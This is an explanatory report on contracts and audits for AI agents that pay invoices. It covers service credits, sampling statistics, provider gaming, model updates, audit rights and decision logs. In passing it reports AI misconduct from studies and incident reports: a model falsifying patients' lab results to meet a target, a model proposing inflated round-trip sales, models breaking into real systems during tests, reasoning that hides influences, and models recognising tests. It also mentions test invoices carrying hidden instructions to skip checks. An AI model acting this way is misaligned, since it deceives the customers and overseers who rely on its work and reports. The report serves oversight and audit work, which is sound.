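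Measured error rates are reliable only while the agent and its work stay much the same. Clerks at ten different providers are unlikely to start making the same mistake on the same day, but ten agents built on one model could. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* mentions a cloud outage in October 2025 that affected many financial firms at once. People notice an outage, but a change in a model's judgement could spread just as widely without attracting attention, and a contract between one customer and one provider is a poor way to detect it. This is the strongest reason for regulators to monitor across firms, as Mills recommends.

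### The outsourcing lawyers' reply

Lawyers who draft these contracts accept that AI undermines some of their assumptions, including the assumption that decisions can be traced, but their answer is to write better contracts. An article in Solicitors Journal for lawyers who advise financial firms calls the contract "the principal risk management instrument" for suppliers that use AI.

In this view, the customer should ask for summaries of the supplier's tests, evidence of any drift in the model's behaviour, and the right to inspect how the supplier supervises and updates its AI. It should also test the supplier's own quality checks, but it rarely needs the model's code or full training data. This approach partly answers the objection that buyers cannot ask for what they cannot name. The company with the six-page invoices can ask how the provider verifies the amounts the agent reads without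 knowing that the model has trouble with tables. A poor answer would be enough reason for concern.

Solicitors Journal also recommends notice before the supplier changes a model, a separate environment where the customer can test the new version, and a right to delay its introduction if the risk is too high. These terms would help keep earlier measurements of the agent's accuracy valid. They work only if the supplier can keep using the old version, which may depend on the model developer. Customers should therefore ask to see the supplier's terms with that developer, and should not accept less protection than the supplier receives.

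The article concedes that checking the supplier's checks has a limit. If the supplier uses AI both to do the work and to review it, the customer can no longer assume the review is independent.

Solicitors Journal compares today's negotiations with AI suppliers over access and oversight to the early days of cloud contracts. Rules such as SYSC 8 helped financial firms obtain better terms from their technology suppliers, so AI suppliers may later accept terms they now refuse. But the Treasury brought four large cloud companies under direct oversight in 2026, because a failure at any of them could affect many firms at once, however well each firm had negotiated.

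## Service levels and service credits

Calculating the service credit for a missed service level takes several steps, and the wording of any one of them can determine whether the provider pays anything.

### From a missed target to a credit

The parties start with a metric, which for the invoice agent might be the number of invoices handled correctly divided by the number received. *Mastering Service Levels in the Digital Age*, a presentation by Mayer Brown lawyers (Peterson, Chen and Velasco, 2020), advises customers to write out the numerator and denominator and define the terms in them. An invoice that the agent refers to staff, for example, could count as correct, as wrong or not at all.

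The contract then sets a target and a measurement window, often a month. A long window can hide a bad week. An agent that gets 2.5% of invoices wrong in one week and 0.4% in each of the other three still meets a 99% target for the month. Some contracts set two targets, a minimum and a higher "expected" level. Missing the minimum is an immediate breach, while missing the expected level becomes a breach only after a certain number of earlier misses.

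Some failures don't count toward a service level. Morgan Lewis' *Service Level Methodology Basics* gives permitted downtime and the customer's failure to do its own part as examples. The parties can remove only the affected cases from the calculation, or they can excuse the provider for the whole period, which is much more generous to the provider.

To put money behind the target, the parties agree how much of the monthly fee the provider can lose (the at-risk amount) and what share of that amount depends on each target (its weighting). San Diego County in California buys computing and telecoms services from a company called Peraton and puts 10% of the monthly fee at risk. The County of San Diego's *Schedule 16.8 — Fee Reductions* gives an example with monthly fees of $100,000 and a missed target that has a weighting of 8%:

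8% × (10% × $100,000) = $800

If the provider misses several targets in a month, the credits add up, but never to more than the $10,000 at risk.

The county's weightings can add up to 200%, a total known as the pool. If they added up to 100%, a provider would lose the whole at-risk amount only by missing every target. The larger pool lets the county double each target's weighting without raising the cap, so missing half the targets by weight costs the provider the full $10,000. But once a provider has lost that much, further misses in the same month cost it nothing.

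If the provider misses the target in consecutive months, the credit rises to 1.5 times the usual amount in the second month and double from the third, so the $800 becomes $1,200 and then $1,600. The provider can also earn back a quarter of a credit for each of the next three months in which it performs well enough, up to 75%. To qualify, its performance must reach halfway between the target and 100%, which is 99.5% for a 99% target.

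Persistent failure can give the customer a right to terminate the contract. Under sample terms from Peterson and colleagues, the customer may terminate if credits exceed half of the total at-risk amount over six months, or if the provider misses the same critical target three months in a row. On the county's figures, a provider that missed one critical target with an 8% weighting for six months would owe $8,400, far below half of the $60,000 at risk. The rule on consecutive misses would let the customer terminate after three months.

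### One wrong payment

Suppose the company has raised the invoice agent's payment limit, and the agent sends $50,000 to the wrong firm. With monthly fees of $100,000, the credit would be $800, or 1.6% of the loss. If a 200% pool doubled the target's weighting to 16%, the credit would be $1,600. Even the full at-risk amount would cover only a fifth of the loss. At $1 an invoice, monthly fees are $20,000, and the credit at the original weighting would be $160.

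The company might well receive nothing. A 99% target allows 200 wrong payments in a month of 20,000 invoices, and a $50,000 error counts the same as a $50 one. The parties could instead measure the share of money paid wrongly. If the average invoice is $300, the agent pays out about $6 million a month, and a single $50,000 error would use up most of a 1% allowance. Peterson and colleagues also describe "one-strike" service levels, which let the customer terminate after a single miss. A payment to new bank details without the required approval would be a good candidate for one.

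If credits are the company's sole remedy, it cannot recover the other $49,200. The sample terms from Peterson and colleagues leave other remedies open, so the customer could also claim damages, up to any overall cap on liability. But damages can be hard to prove, and contracts often exclude some of the losses that matter most. A larger at-risk amount would only partly solve the problem because the supplier may include it in its price, as Morgan Lewis points out.

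### What a sample of 500 invoices can show

To claim even $800, the company has to show that the agent missed its target. Suppose the company's staff check 500 randomly chosen invoices a month. An agent exactly on target, with a true error rate of 1%, would average five errors in that sample. If six or more errors counted as a miss, the agent would fail by chance in about 38% of months.

The company could raise the threshold to 10 errors. If each invoice has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the company would then get a false alarm only about 3% of the time. But if the true rate is 2%, twice what the contract allows, it would have about a 46% chance of overlooking a month with 400 wrong payments.

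A larger sample helps. With 2,000 invoices and a threshold of 30 errors, the rule gives a false alarm about 2% of the time and catches a 2% error rate about 96% of the time. However, at five minutes an invoice, checking takes about 167 hours instead of 42.

To avoid relying on small samples, the County of San Diego calculates customer satisfaction only after receiving 378 survey responses. If fewer arrive in a month, they carry over to the next. Waiting is reasonable for a survey, but an AI agent could keep repeating a mistake during the wait.

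### Errors with a common cause

The calculations above assume that errors are independent. That is a fair approximation for 20 clerks, but not for copies of an agent that share a model and instructions, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

Two agents could both get 1% of invoices wrong over the long run but differ in when the errors occur. One makes about 200 scattered mistakes every month. The other makes none in nine months out of ten, but in the tenth a fault causes it to get 2,000 invoices wrong. A random sample from one month would give a reasonable estimate of either agent's error rate that month, but it would be a poor guide to the second agent's next month. If the bad months occur at random, a six-month trial has a 53% chance of containing none of them.

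Shared causes also make a sample less informative if staff check invoices in batches, such as 20 from each of 25 suppliers. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by the "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of invoices in a batch and ρ measures how strongly errors within a batch are correlated, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if every batch is either entirely right or entirely wrong. With ρ at 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, and the 500 invoices provide about as much information as 104 independent ones.

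Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) allowed for the same problem in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, which tested whether agents would break ethical, legal or safety rules to reach a performance target. They used 40 simulated work scenarios, each with two versions of the instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs. Because two runs of the same scenario are not independent, the researchers based their calculation on 40 scenarios and could rule out only failure rates above 8.8%, with 95% confidence. Treating the 80 runs as independent would have roughly halved that figure and made the model look safer than the evidence justified.

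For the same reason, ten satisfied customers are weaker evidence than they seem if all their agents run on one model.

### Checking every invoice

Companies check samples because people's time is expensive, but software may now be cheap enough to check everything. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), AI agents ran simulated coffee businesses for 90 days, taking hundreds to thousands of actions per firm. The average model cost for the evaluated firm ranged from about $2 to $156, depending on the model. Checking invoices is different work, but even at 10 cents each, checking all 20,000 with software would cost $2,000 a month, while people would need more than 1,600 hours.

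Ordinary code can do many checks without an AI model, such as finding repeated invoice numbers, changed bank details and totals that differ from the purchase order.

Checking every invoice avoids sampling error, but the checker can also be wrong. If it runs on the same model as the agent, it may misread the same table and approve the mistake. A different model or ordinary code is safer, and staff should still check a random sample of the invoices that the checker passes.

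A new way of measuring can also change the score even when the service stays the same. Peterson and colleagues give the example of a service where users report 25 failures, the supplier's employees log 50 and an automatic monitor identifies 100. A company that based its target on user reports and then installed the monitor would see recorded failures quadruple. It should run both methods side by side before setting a new target.

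### AgentSLA

Software can monitor a service level only if the level is written in a form the software can process. *AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) proposes such a form for AI agents, consisting of a quality model, which lists what is worth measuring, and a language for writing the targets.

The quality model extends ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality that covers qualities such as reliability and security. Jouneaux and Cabot add others that matter more for AI, including autonomy (how often the agent needs more information from the user), environmental impact, how well people can understand the agent's decisions, and how consistent its answers are. They suggest metrics for many of these, but acknowledge that some, such as creativity, have no known precise measure.

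The language uses JSON, a common text format for data. Each term of an agreement specifies the agent it covers, the target, and any conditions that must hold before the target applies. In Jouneaux and Cabot's example, the agent must begin its replies within one second on average over the last ten messages.

The language also gives each metric an uncertainty value, because an agent's output varies and this makes any measurement less exact. A "drift" metric subtracts the average for the previous period from the average for the latest one. The company could use it to require that the invoice agent's accuracy never fall by more than half a percentage point from one week to the next. An agent that lost 0.2 points a week would meet this requirement every week and still be two points worse after ten weeks, so the company would also need a fixed minimum for accuracy.

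AgentSLA is so far mainly a notation for writing agreements. Its software checks that an agreement follows the notation's rules but does not yet create the monitors that would measure an agent's work. Jouneaux and Cabot discussed the quality model with partners in a research project and say it has been only partially validated in real systems. Users cannot add their own metrics, so a company could set a target for accuracy but not for the amount of money sent to the wrong account.

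The standard protocol for messages between agents does not include such agreements, so an agent that receives one will ignore it. Jouneaux and Cabot's terms also contain no credits or other consequences for a missed target. The parties would still need a conventional contract for those.

### How providers game targets

When money depends on a number, a provider can improve the number without improving the work. BT, the largest supplier of business data lines in the UK, did this with an exclusion. Its network division, Openreach, had 30 working days to install certain lines for other telecoms companies. After that, it owed a month's rental for each day of delay, up to 60 days. The exclusion let Openreach extend the deadline in some circumstances by treating the customer as having agreed to the extension.

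Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found in its *Confirmation Decision under Section 96C of the Communications Act 2003* (2017) that Openreach systematically applied these extensions retrospectively in 2013 and 2014, even to closed orders, to reduce what it owed. Ofcom had evidence that senior managers did this deliberately, and it fined BT £42 million. BT also set aside £300 million to compensate customers, according to Silicon UK's *Ofcom Fines BT £42m For Breaching Ethernet Contract Commitments*. BT accepted that it had fallen short, but Openreach said the issue was unrepresentative of the vast majority of its work.

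These payments were big enough to worry executives, and BT responded with both manipulation and steps to deliver lines faster. Larger credits may therefore produce both better work and more manipulation. A customer can make manipulation harder by accepting an exclusion only if the provider claims it, with reasons, before the deadline.

People sometimes falsify figures even when the contract puts little money at stake. Serco ran the out-of-hours doctors' service in Cornwall, England. The National Audit Office's *Memorandum on the provision of the out-of-hours GP service in Cornwall* (2013) reports that two employees made 252 unauthorised changes to performance data in six months. As a result, Serco overstated its compliance with national requirements seven times. The changes did not affect what the local health authority paid. BBC News' *Serco out-of-hours GP service in Cornwall had 'bullying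 culture'* reports that Serco later offered to repay £85,000 in performance-related bonuses for that year's work.

The altered records made up 0.2% of all interactions, so a random check of 500 interactions would have included only one of them on average. A log that nobody can edit without leaving a trace would have been a better defence than sampling.

A provider can also improve its results by avoiding difficult cases. Koning and Heinrich (2013), in *Cream Skimming, Parking, and Other Intended and Unintended Effects*, studied private companies that the Dutch benefits agency hired to find work for unemployed and disabled people. Between 2002 and 2005, the agency moved more of its contracts to terms that paid a company only if the client got a job. Some companies responded by sending clients back to the agency or by "parking" them, which meant keeping them as clients but doing little for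 them.

The gaming happened mostly with small groups of clients, where a few failures could cost the company a large share of its income. The new terms increased job placements among people who were easier to place, but the jobs did not last longer, and people with poor prospects did no better. Koning and Heinrich found that the gaming had little effect on overall results, so it did not cancel out the gains.

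The provider of the invoice agent could set it to refer every difficult invoice to the customer's staff. If referred invoices don't count toward the accuracy score, the score would rise while the customer did more of the work. The customer could limit the referral rate and also check a sample of referrals to see how many the agent should have handled.

*An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) found that strategic reporting in a large government organisation harmed the organisation's real goal as well as making its accounts misleading. Gaming is difficult to observe directly, but *A General Test of Gaming*, also by Courty and Marschke, suggests an indirect test. If a measure tracks the real goal less closely once rewards depend on it, somebody is probably gaming it. The company could record the agent's accuracy score and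 the number of supplier complaints for several months before introducing credits. If the score improved after credits began but complaints stayed the same, the company would have reason to investigate.

### Whom a credit moves

An AI agent has no income to lose, so when the provider gives an $800 credit, the agent goes on paying invoices as before. The credit works only if it leads a manager at the provider to have the agent's model, instructions or permissions changed.

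Suppose a repair would take an engineer 40 hours at $100 an hour, for a total of $4,000. A manager who considered only this customer's $800 credit might decide to wait. With the County of San Diego's multipliers, the credits would exceed the cost of the repair in the fourth month. But if the fault affected 20 customers on the same terms, the provider would owe $16,000 in the first month, and one repair could fix the problem for all of them. A mistake in a shared model affects many customers, which gives the provider a stronger reason to correct it.

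If the fault is in the model itself, the provider may be unable to fix it. The provider can add checks, use another model or wait for the model's developer to fix it. The developer loses nothing when the provider pays a credit, unless the contract between them passes the cost on.

A credit also leaves the cause of the failure unexplained. Peterson and colleagues would require the supplier to analyse the root cause within 15 days, then correct it and show that the correction is permanent. The invoice agent's provider could show this by rerunning the failed invoices with new ones of the same type. This may be more useful to the customer than the $800.

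A provider might also try to pass the pressure on by including the target in the agent's instructions, which can backfire. In one scenario from Li and colleagues, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model changed the laboratory results of the 25 who did not and described this as correcting data errors. Across the 12 models tested, the share of runs with serious violations ranged from zero to 62.8%, and for most models it was at least 25%. Some scenarios contained deliberate loopholes, and the researchers warn against treating these figures as estimates of violation rates in real use.

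More recent models can behave similarly. When Sugiura and colleagues gave two competing coffee roasters a revenue target, GPT-6 Astra proposed that the firms sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could report higher revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every proposal, but other models often accepted. Providers should be cautious about giving an agent its own performance target. Whatever the instructions, the score should come from records the agent cannot change, such as bank statements.

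Service levels may also improve how people at the two companies work together. *Management of Information Technology Outsourcing Relationships* (Goo, Kishore and Rao, 2004) surveyed South Korean companies that outsourced IT work. Of the 150 people who had agreed to take part, 92 responded. They rated how thoroughly their service level agreements covered 11 topics in three groups: basic objectives and responsibilities, plans for change, and governance. Governance included communication, measurement, disputes and penalties.

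More thorough agreements were associated with greater commitment and stronger shared norms, such as flexibility and openness with information. These in turn were associated with more trust and better conflict resolution. Governance terms had the strongest link with shared norms. A one standard deviation increase in the thoroughness of governance terms corresponded to a 0.495 standard deviation increase in those norms, compared with 0.294 for basic objectives and 0.268 for change plans.

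Only customers answered the survey, and only once, so companies that already worked well together may have written better agreements. Later research among South Korean IT executives found that detailed terms on future change could dampen trust and commitment, and might act as a substitute for them. Any benefit to the relationship depends on people at the provider who can discuss a bad month and agree what to do about it. A provider that replaces its clerks with AI agents can keep those people, and customers have good reason to insist that it does.

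### Model updates and the measured baseline

Customers sometimes set a target by measuring performance in the first months of a contract, a practice called baselining. Peterson and colleagues list it among the common pitfalls. The first months are often unusually difficult, and the provider has little reason to do its best if poor results would give it an easier target.

An agent's baseline also applies only to one combination of model, instructions and tools. A newer model is not necessarily better at the customer's task or at following rules. Li and colleagues compared models with their predecessors and found that the rate of violations had risen in four product families and fallen in five. If the provider changes the model in March, accuracy figures from January and February may be of little use in April.

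Customers can respond with a version-pinning clause, which names the model version and bars the provider from changing it without consent. The clause should also cover the agent's instructions and tools, because a change to either can affect the results as much as a new model can. It works best alongside the advance notice and separate test environment that Solicitors Journal recommends.

The notice period has to be long enough for the company to compare the old and new versions properly. It could run both on the same 2,000 past invoices, with payments switched off, and count the invoices that only one version got right. Suppose only the old version was right on 25 invoices and only the new version was right on 10. If the two were equally accurate and their errors independent, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. Staff should also read the 25 invoices that only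 the old version got right. If they all came from one supplier, the provider may need to make only a small repair, and the company could send that supplier's invoices to staff in the meantime.

A pinned version can't always be kept, because the developer may withdraw it or the provider may need to replace it quickly to fix a security flaw. A workable clause would keep the old version until the new one passes the test or the developer withdraws the old one. If the new version has to start work before it passes, the company could lower the agent's payment limit and have staff approve more invoices until it has new measurements.

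A provider will probably ask to exclude any failures that follow an update by the model's developer. The customer has good reason to refuse, because the provider chose the model and can better test a replacement. The County of San Diego's service levels cannot fall below their starting levels unless both sides agree, and a similar term would keep the target from dropping if a new model performs worse. The county also holds back a tenth of each month's charges, which the contractor earns by meeting milestones that the county chooses every six months after discussing them with the contractor. A customer could use such a milestone to hold back part of the provider's fee until an updated model passes the test.

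## Audit rights

The provider often produces the figures that service levels depend on. An audit lets the customer check those figures and look for problems that no service level measures, such as a shared password or a reviewer who approves everything.

### What the clause grants

The EU's DORA is a good model for an audit clause. It binds financial firms, but any customer can use its wording. DORA's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (2022) requires a single written contract that includes the service levels and describes every service clearly and completely.

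Contracts for critical or important functions must also give the financial firm, any auditor it appoints and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", according to the text that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces. All three may copy documents critical to the provider's operations on site, and the provider may not use other contract terms or its own policies to obstruct them. The provider must also cooperate in the firm's threat-led penetration tests, in which security specialists imitate real attackers.

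For the invoice agent, a clause on this model would cover:

- records, including the decision log, test results and complaints from suppliers;
- systems, including the agent's settings and permissions and a separate copy for testing;
- premises where people supervise the agent or handle the company's data;
- staff, including the engineers who change the agent's instructions and the people who review its work;
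- subcontractors, including the hosting company and the model developer;
- access for the company's regulator and its financial auditors on the same terms.

Audit rights are hardest to extend to subcontractors. A provider can't give its customer a right to inspect the model developer unless it has obtained that right itself, and a small provider that buys a model on standard terms probably hasn't.

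### Shared reports in place of visits

Unrestricted access is awkward for a provider whose systems hold many clients' data. Someone who submitted a question about DORA to EIOPA called the phrase "very troublesome". Article 30 lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect other clients' rights. The European Union's *Article 8 Contractual clauses*, which sets out more detailed rules, allows several customers of one provider to pool their audits and tests. Firms may also use the provider's certificates and audit reports, but may not rely on those alone over time.

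Such reports are much older than DORA. Without them, a provider with 500 clients could spend most of the year answering the same questions from 500 auditors. In 1992 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants issued a standard called SAS 70, under which one auditor examined a service company's controls and all its clients' auditors could use the result. The standard dealt with controls that affect clients' financial statements, but many customers treated a SAS 70 report as a general certificate of security. The institute introduced SOC 2 reports around 2011 to cover security and related matters.

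A SOC 2 auditor always examines security. The provider can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and with authorisation. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also tests whether those controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

A provider could therefore have a clean report on security while its agent paid the wrong invoices every day. Adding processing integrity to the report would help, but the auditor would still be testing the provider's controls, such as whether someone investigates rejected payments, and not the accuracy of one customer's invoices. The report may also exclude the model developer because it is a subcontractor. If the report's period ended in June, it does not cover a model that the provider introduced in September.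 A company that relies on one of these reports should at least check that the report's scope and dates cover the agent it uses.

### How often banks audit

Customers with strong audit rights don't always use them. The ECB's *Outsourcing register* (2024) covers 109 large banks, which had 29,022 contracts for critical functions. The banks themselves judged that 3,507 of these (12%) did not comply with EU outsourcing guidelines. They had not audited 2,123 of the non-compliant contracts (about 60%) in the past three years. They had also not properly assessed the risks of about 20% of them in that time, according to the ECB's *Rise in outsourcing calls for attention* (2024).

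The 60% covers only the 2,123 non-compliant contracts, which make up 7% of all contracts for critical functions. The published figures do not show how many of the 25,515 compliant contracts the banks had audited. Some contracts may count as non-compliant because nobody audited them, which would raise the percentage. However, banks may assess their own compliance too leniently, and the ECB warns that more contracts could be non-compliant than they reported.

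The number of contracts may be part of the explanation. The banks had an average of 98 contracts each with outside providers for critical functions, and one had 1,512. Almost two thirds of all critical contracts were with companies in the bank's own group, which a bank may feel less need to inspect.

### TSB and its supplier's letter

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, had such a supplier. In April 2018 it moved its services to a new computer platform built by SABIS, the IT business of its Spanish parent, Sabadell. Online, telephone and mobile banking began to fail almost immediately. The problems reached all 550 branches, and some lasted for months. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB £18.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2022).

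The Prudential Regulation Authority also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise SABIS. Abarca had run SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB. The regulator's *Final Notice* (2023) describes how he came to rely on SABIS's assurances.

About two weeks before the move, SABIS sent TSB a letter saying it was confident the platform was ready. In the letter, SABIS gave early results from some tests, said others were unfinished, and referred to confirmations it had received or expected from its own critical suppliers. Abarca then wrote a single paragraph in the memo recommending the move, stating that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied the bank could rely on its confirmation. Neither his memo nor the board's papers included the letter.

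The regulator found that the letter and the suppliers' confirmations consisted partly of good intentions and expectations rather than facts about finished work. The suppliers' statements contained caveats, and Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined them critically. A few services had already gone live on the platform and run into problems, but he did not ensure that the bank formally reassessed SABIS in response. The regulator also found that it was not enough for the suppliers to have signed contracts that met its rules.

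Faults in configuration, capacity and coding directly caused most of the technical problems. The notice concludes that Abarca's failings contributed to the disruption, but it does not establish that closer questioning would have found every fault.

The provider of an invoice agent might write that a new model "is performing well" and that it is confident of meeting the accuracy target. A customer who accepts this is in the same position as TSB. It would be better for the provider to report that on 3 March it ran 2,000 past invoices through the new version, that 14 came out wrong, and that it has not yet tested invoices in foreign currencies, and to attach a list of the 14 errors. The customer could then rerun some of those invoices itself and have its staff handle foreign-currency payments until the provider had tested them. Whoever summarises the statement for senior managers should attach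 the original.

### Reconstructing one payment

Suppose a supplier complains in June that it never received $4,800 for an invoice from March. The payment was below the agent's $5,000 limit, so nobody at the company saw it. To find out what happened, an auditor would need a decision log containing:

- the invoice exactly as it arrived, with the sender and time;
- the invoice number, amount and bank details that the agent read from it;
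- copies of the purchase order, delivery record and supplier's entry as they stood when the agent consulted them;
- the versions of the model, instructions and tools in use, and the permissions and limits in force;
- each request the agent made to another system and the reply it received, in order and with times;
- any referral to a person, including who that person was, what they saw and what they decided;
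- the payment instruction and the bank's confirmation;
- any later correction, with the original entry still readable.

In this case, the log might show that the agent read the account number correctly and used a software tool to compare it with the one on file. The tool reported no change because it ignored the last two digits. The model made no mistake, so testing the model alone would not have revealed the fault.

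Running the invoice through the agent again can't replace these records, because the agent may respond differently, and by June the model, the purchase order and the supplier's entry may all have changed.

The auditor also must confirm that the log is complete. Every payment on the company's bank statements should have an entry, and the totals should agree. The Ministry of Justice had no such check on its tagging bills. The provider can help by sending the company a copy of the log each day, to storage that neither the agent nor the provider's staff can alter.

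### An agent's account of its reasons

Many agents also write text that explains their decisions, either as reasoning before they act, often called a chain of thought, or as an explanation later when someone asks. Neither is a record of what happened, so the log should keep both separate from the actions.

An explanation written afterwards is weaker evidence than a record made at the time. An agent asked in June to explain a payment it made in March doesn't remember the payment and has only the records someone gives it. It can write a plausible explanation from those records, but so could a person who had nothing to do with the payment.

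The reasoning a model writes as it works can also mislead. In an experiment reported in 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions and examined cases where a hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and results from test questions may not carry over to tasks such as paying invoices.

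Newer evidence is less precise but still gives reason for caution. In Li and colleagues' test, the model that changed patients' laboratory results described the changes as correcting data errors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies "motivated reasoning" as one of the problems behind incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests. A model that reasons this way may give a seemingly sincere justification for a step it should not take, and an auditor who reads only the justification may agree with it.

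Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists the exposure of models' reasoning to "grading pressure" among the report's topics. If training rewards reasoning that looks good to a grader, a model may learn to write such reasoning without changing what it does. The customer may not see the original reasoning anyway, since some developers show ordinary users only a summary.

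An auditor can still use the agent's explanations as leads. If the agent wrote that it had checked a supplier's bank details, the log should contain a request to the supplier file. If it wrote that it held an invoice because the delivery record was missing, the auditor can add the record to a test copy and see whether the agent then pays. If it still doesn't, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

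Clerks, like agents, make excuses and misremember. But an auditor can interview several clerks separately, and one of them may volunteer something nobody thought to ask about, as the former G4S call-centre worker did. Questioning several copies of the same agent does not give the auditor independent accounts.

### Repeated tests on chosen cases

An agent is much easier to test than a clerk. A clerk who received the same invoice 100 times would soon notice, and would probably be more careful afterward. An auditor can give an agent the same invoice 100 times, in a fresh session each time, then change one detail and repeat the test.

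Useful test cases for the invoice agent include an invoice one dollar over the limit, a duplicate under a new file name, a table that continues onto a second page, and a familiar supplier with new bank details. The auditor should also include invoices with hidden instructions to skip the agent's checks, because a fraudster might try that. If the agent wrongly pays none of 300 varied invoices with changed bank details, and its errors are independent, the auditor can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such invoices is below about 1%.

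Repeating a test matters because an agent may behave badly only some of the time. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a cybersecurity exercise with access to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a single run would have a 79% chance of missing the behaviour, five runs a 31% chance, and 20 runs a chance below 1%.

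The model was running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models, so these figures do not predict how often it would misbehave in ordinary use. The episode is also a warning to auditors that a test can do real damage. A company testing its invoice agent should make sure the payment system blocks every test payment.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their users, gives this as one reason why testing a finished model is not enough. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers all its uses. The invoice auditor can make tests harder to recognise by mixing realistic test invoices into the normal queue. Checking the procedures requires traditional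 audit work, including interviews with the people who are supposed to read the alerts.

### A complete log still needs a good search

Software can record every step an agent takes, which no employer could do for its clerks. But finding the important entries in that record takes further work, as Anthropic learned when it looked for cases in which its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests.

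Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did). The scan found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. To disclose incidents quickly, Anthropic used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, but the agent missed a set that contained a fourth incident. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

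Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious or worse.

The fourth incident had been in the logs since January, but nobody had looked in the right place. Anthropic found it partly because it had to assemble evidence for an outsider, a benefit of audits that doesn't depend on the auditor's skill. The wider search still relied on Claude to review Claude models' transcripts, so the reviewer could share some of those models' blind spots.

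With 20,000 invoices a month, the company can search its log much more thoroughly. Ordinary code can list every unapproved payment to new bank details, and the auditor can sample the rest.

### Auditors inside the model developers

Few customers can audit a model developer themselves, but in the autumn of 2026 two developers began to admit outside assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have employee-like access and would publish its results. It said evaluators needed expertise and independence, including having no equity in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six people would have company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions,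 though it can require some redactions.

OpenAI then published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The terms are narrower, judging by announcements from two of them, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
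|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people, ongoing | Six weeks from early December | Six people, four months |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected tests and transcripts | Set areas of training, testing and internal use |
| Publication | No veto by Anthropic, but it can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Public reports, with a right to explain their limits |

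Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI also decides whether to give Transluce more access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted report.

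That is less than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to others, that no standards yet existed for such work, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements.

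Anyone who has audited a supplier would recognize Von Arx's complaint. Employees can point out things an auditor did not know to look for, and they are less likely to do so if the employer chooses who may speak. OpenAI can reasonably protect its secrets, but it could do that by restricting what assessors publish instead of whom they meet.

Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI's principles for assessors also ask for time to fix problems before publication. This makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but until then a company already using the model may not know about a problem that the developer does.

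### What METR found, and what it could publish

METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report came from an earlier and more limited arrangement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, and it includes Claude's review of that argument. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked their review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

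METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version also led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

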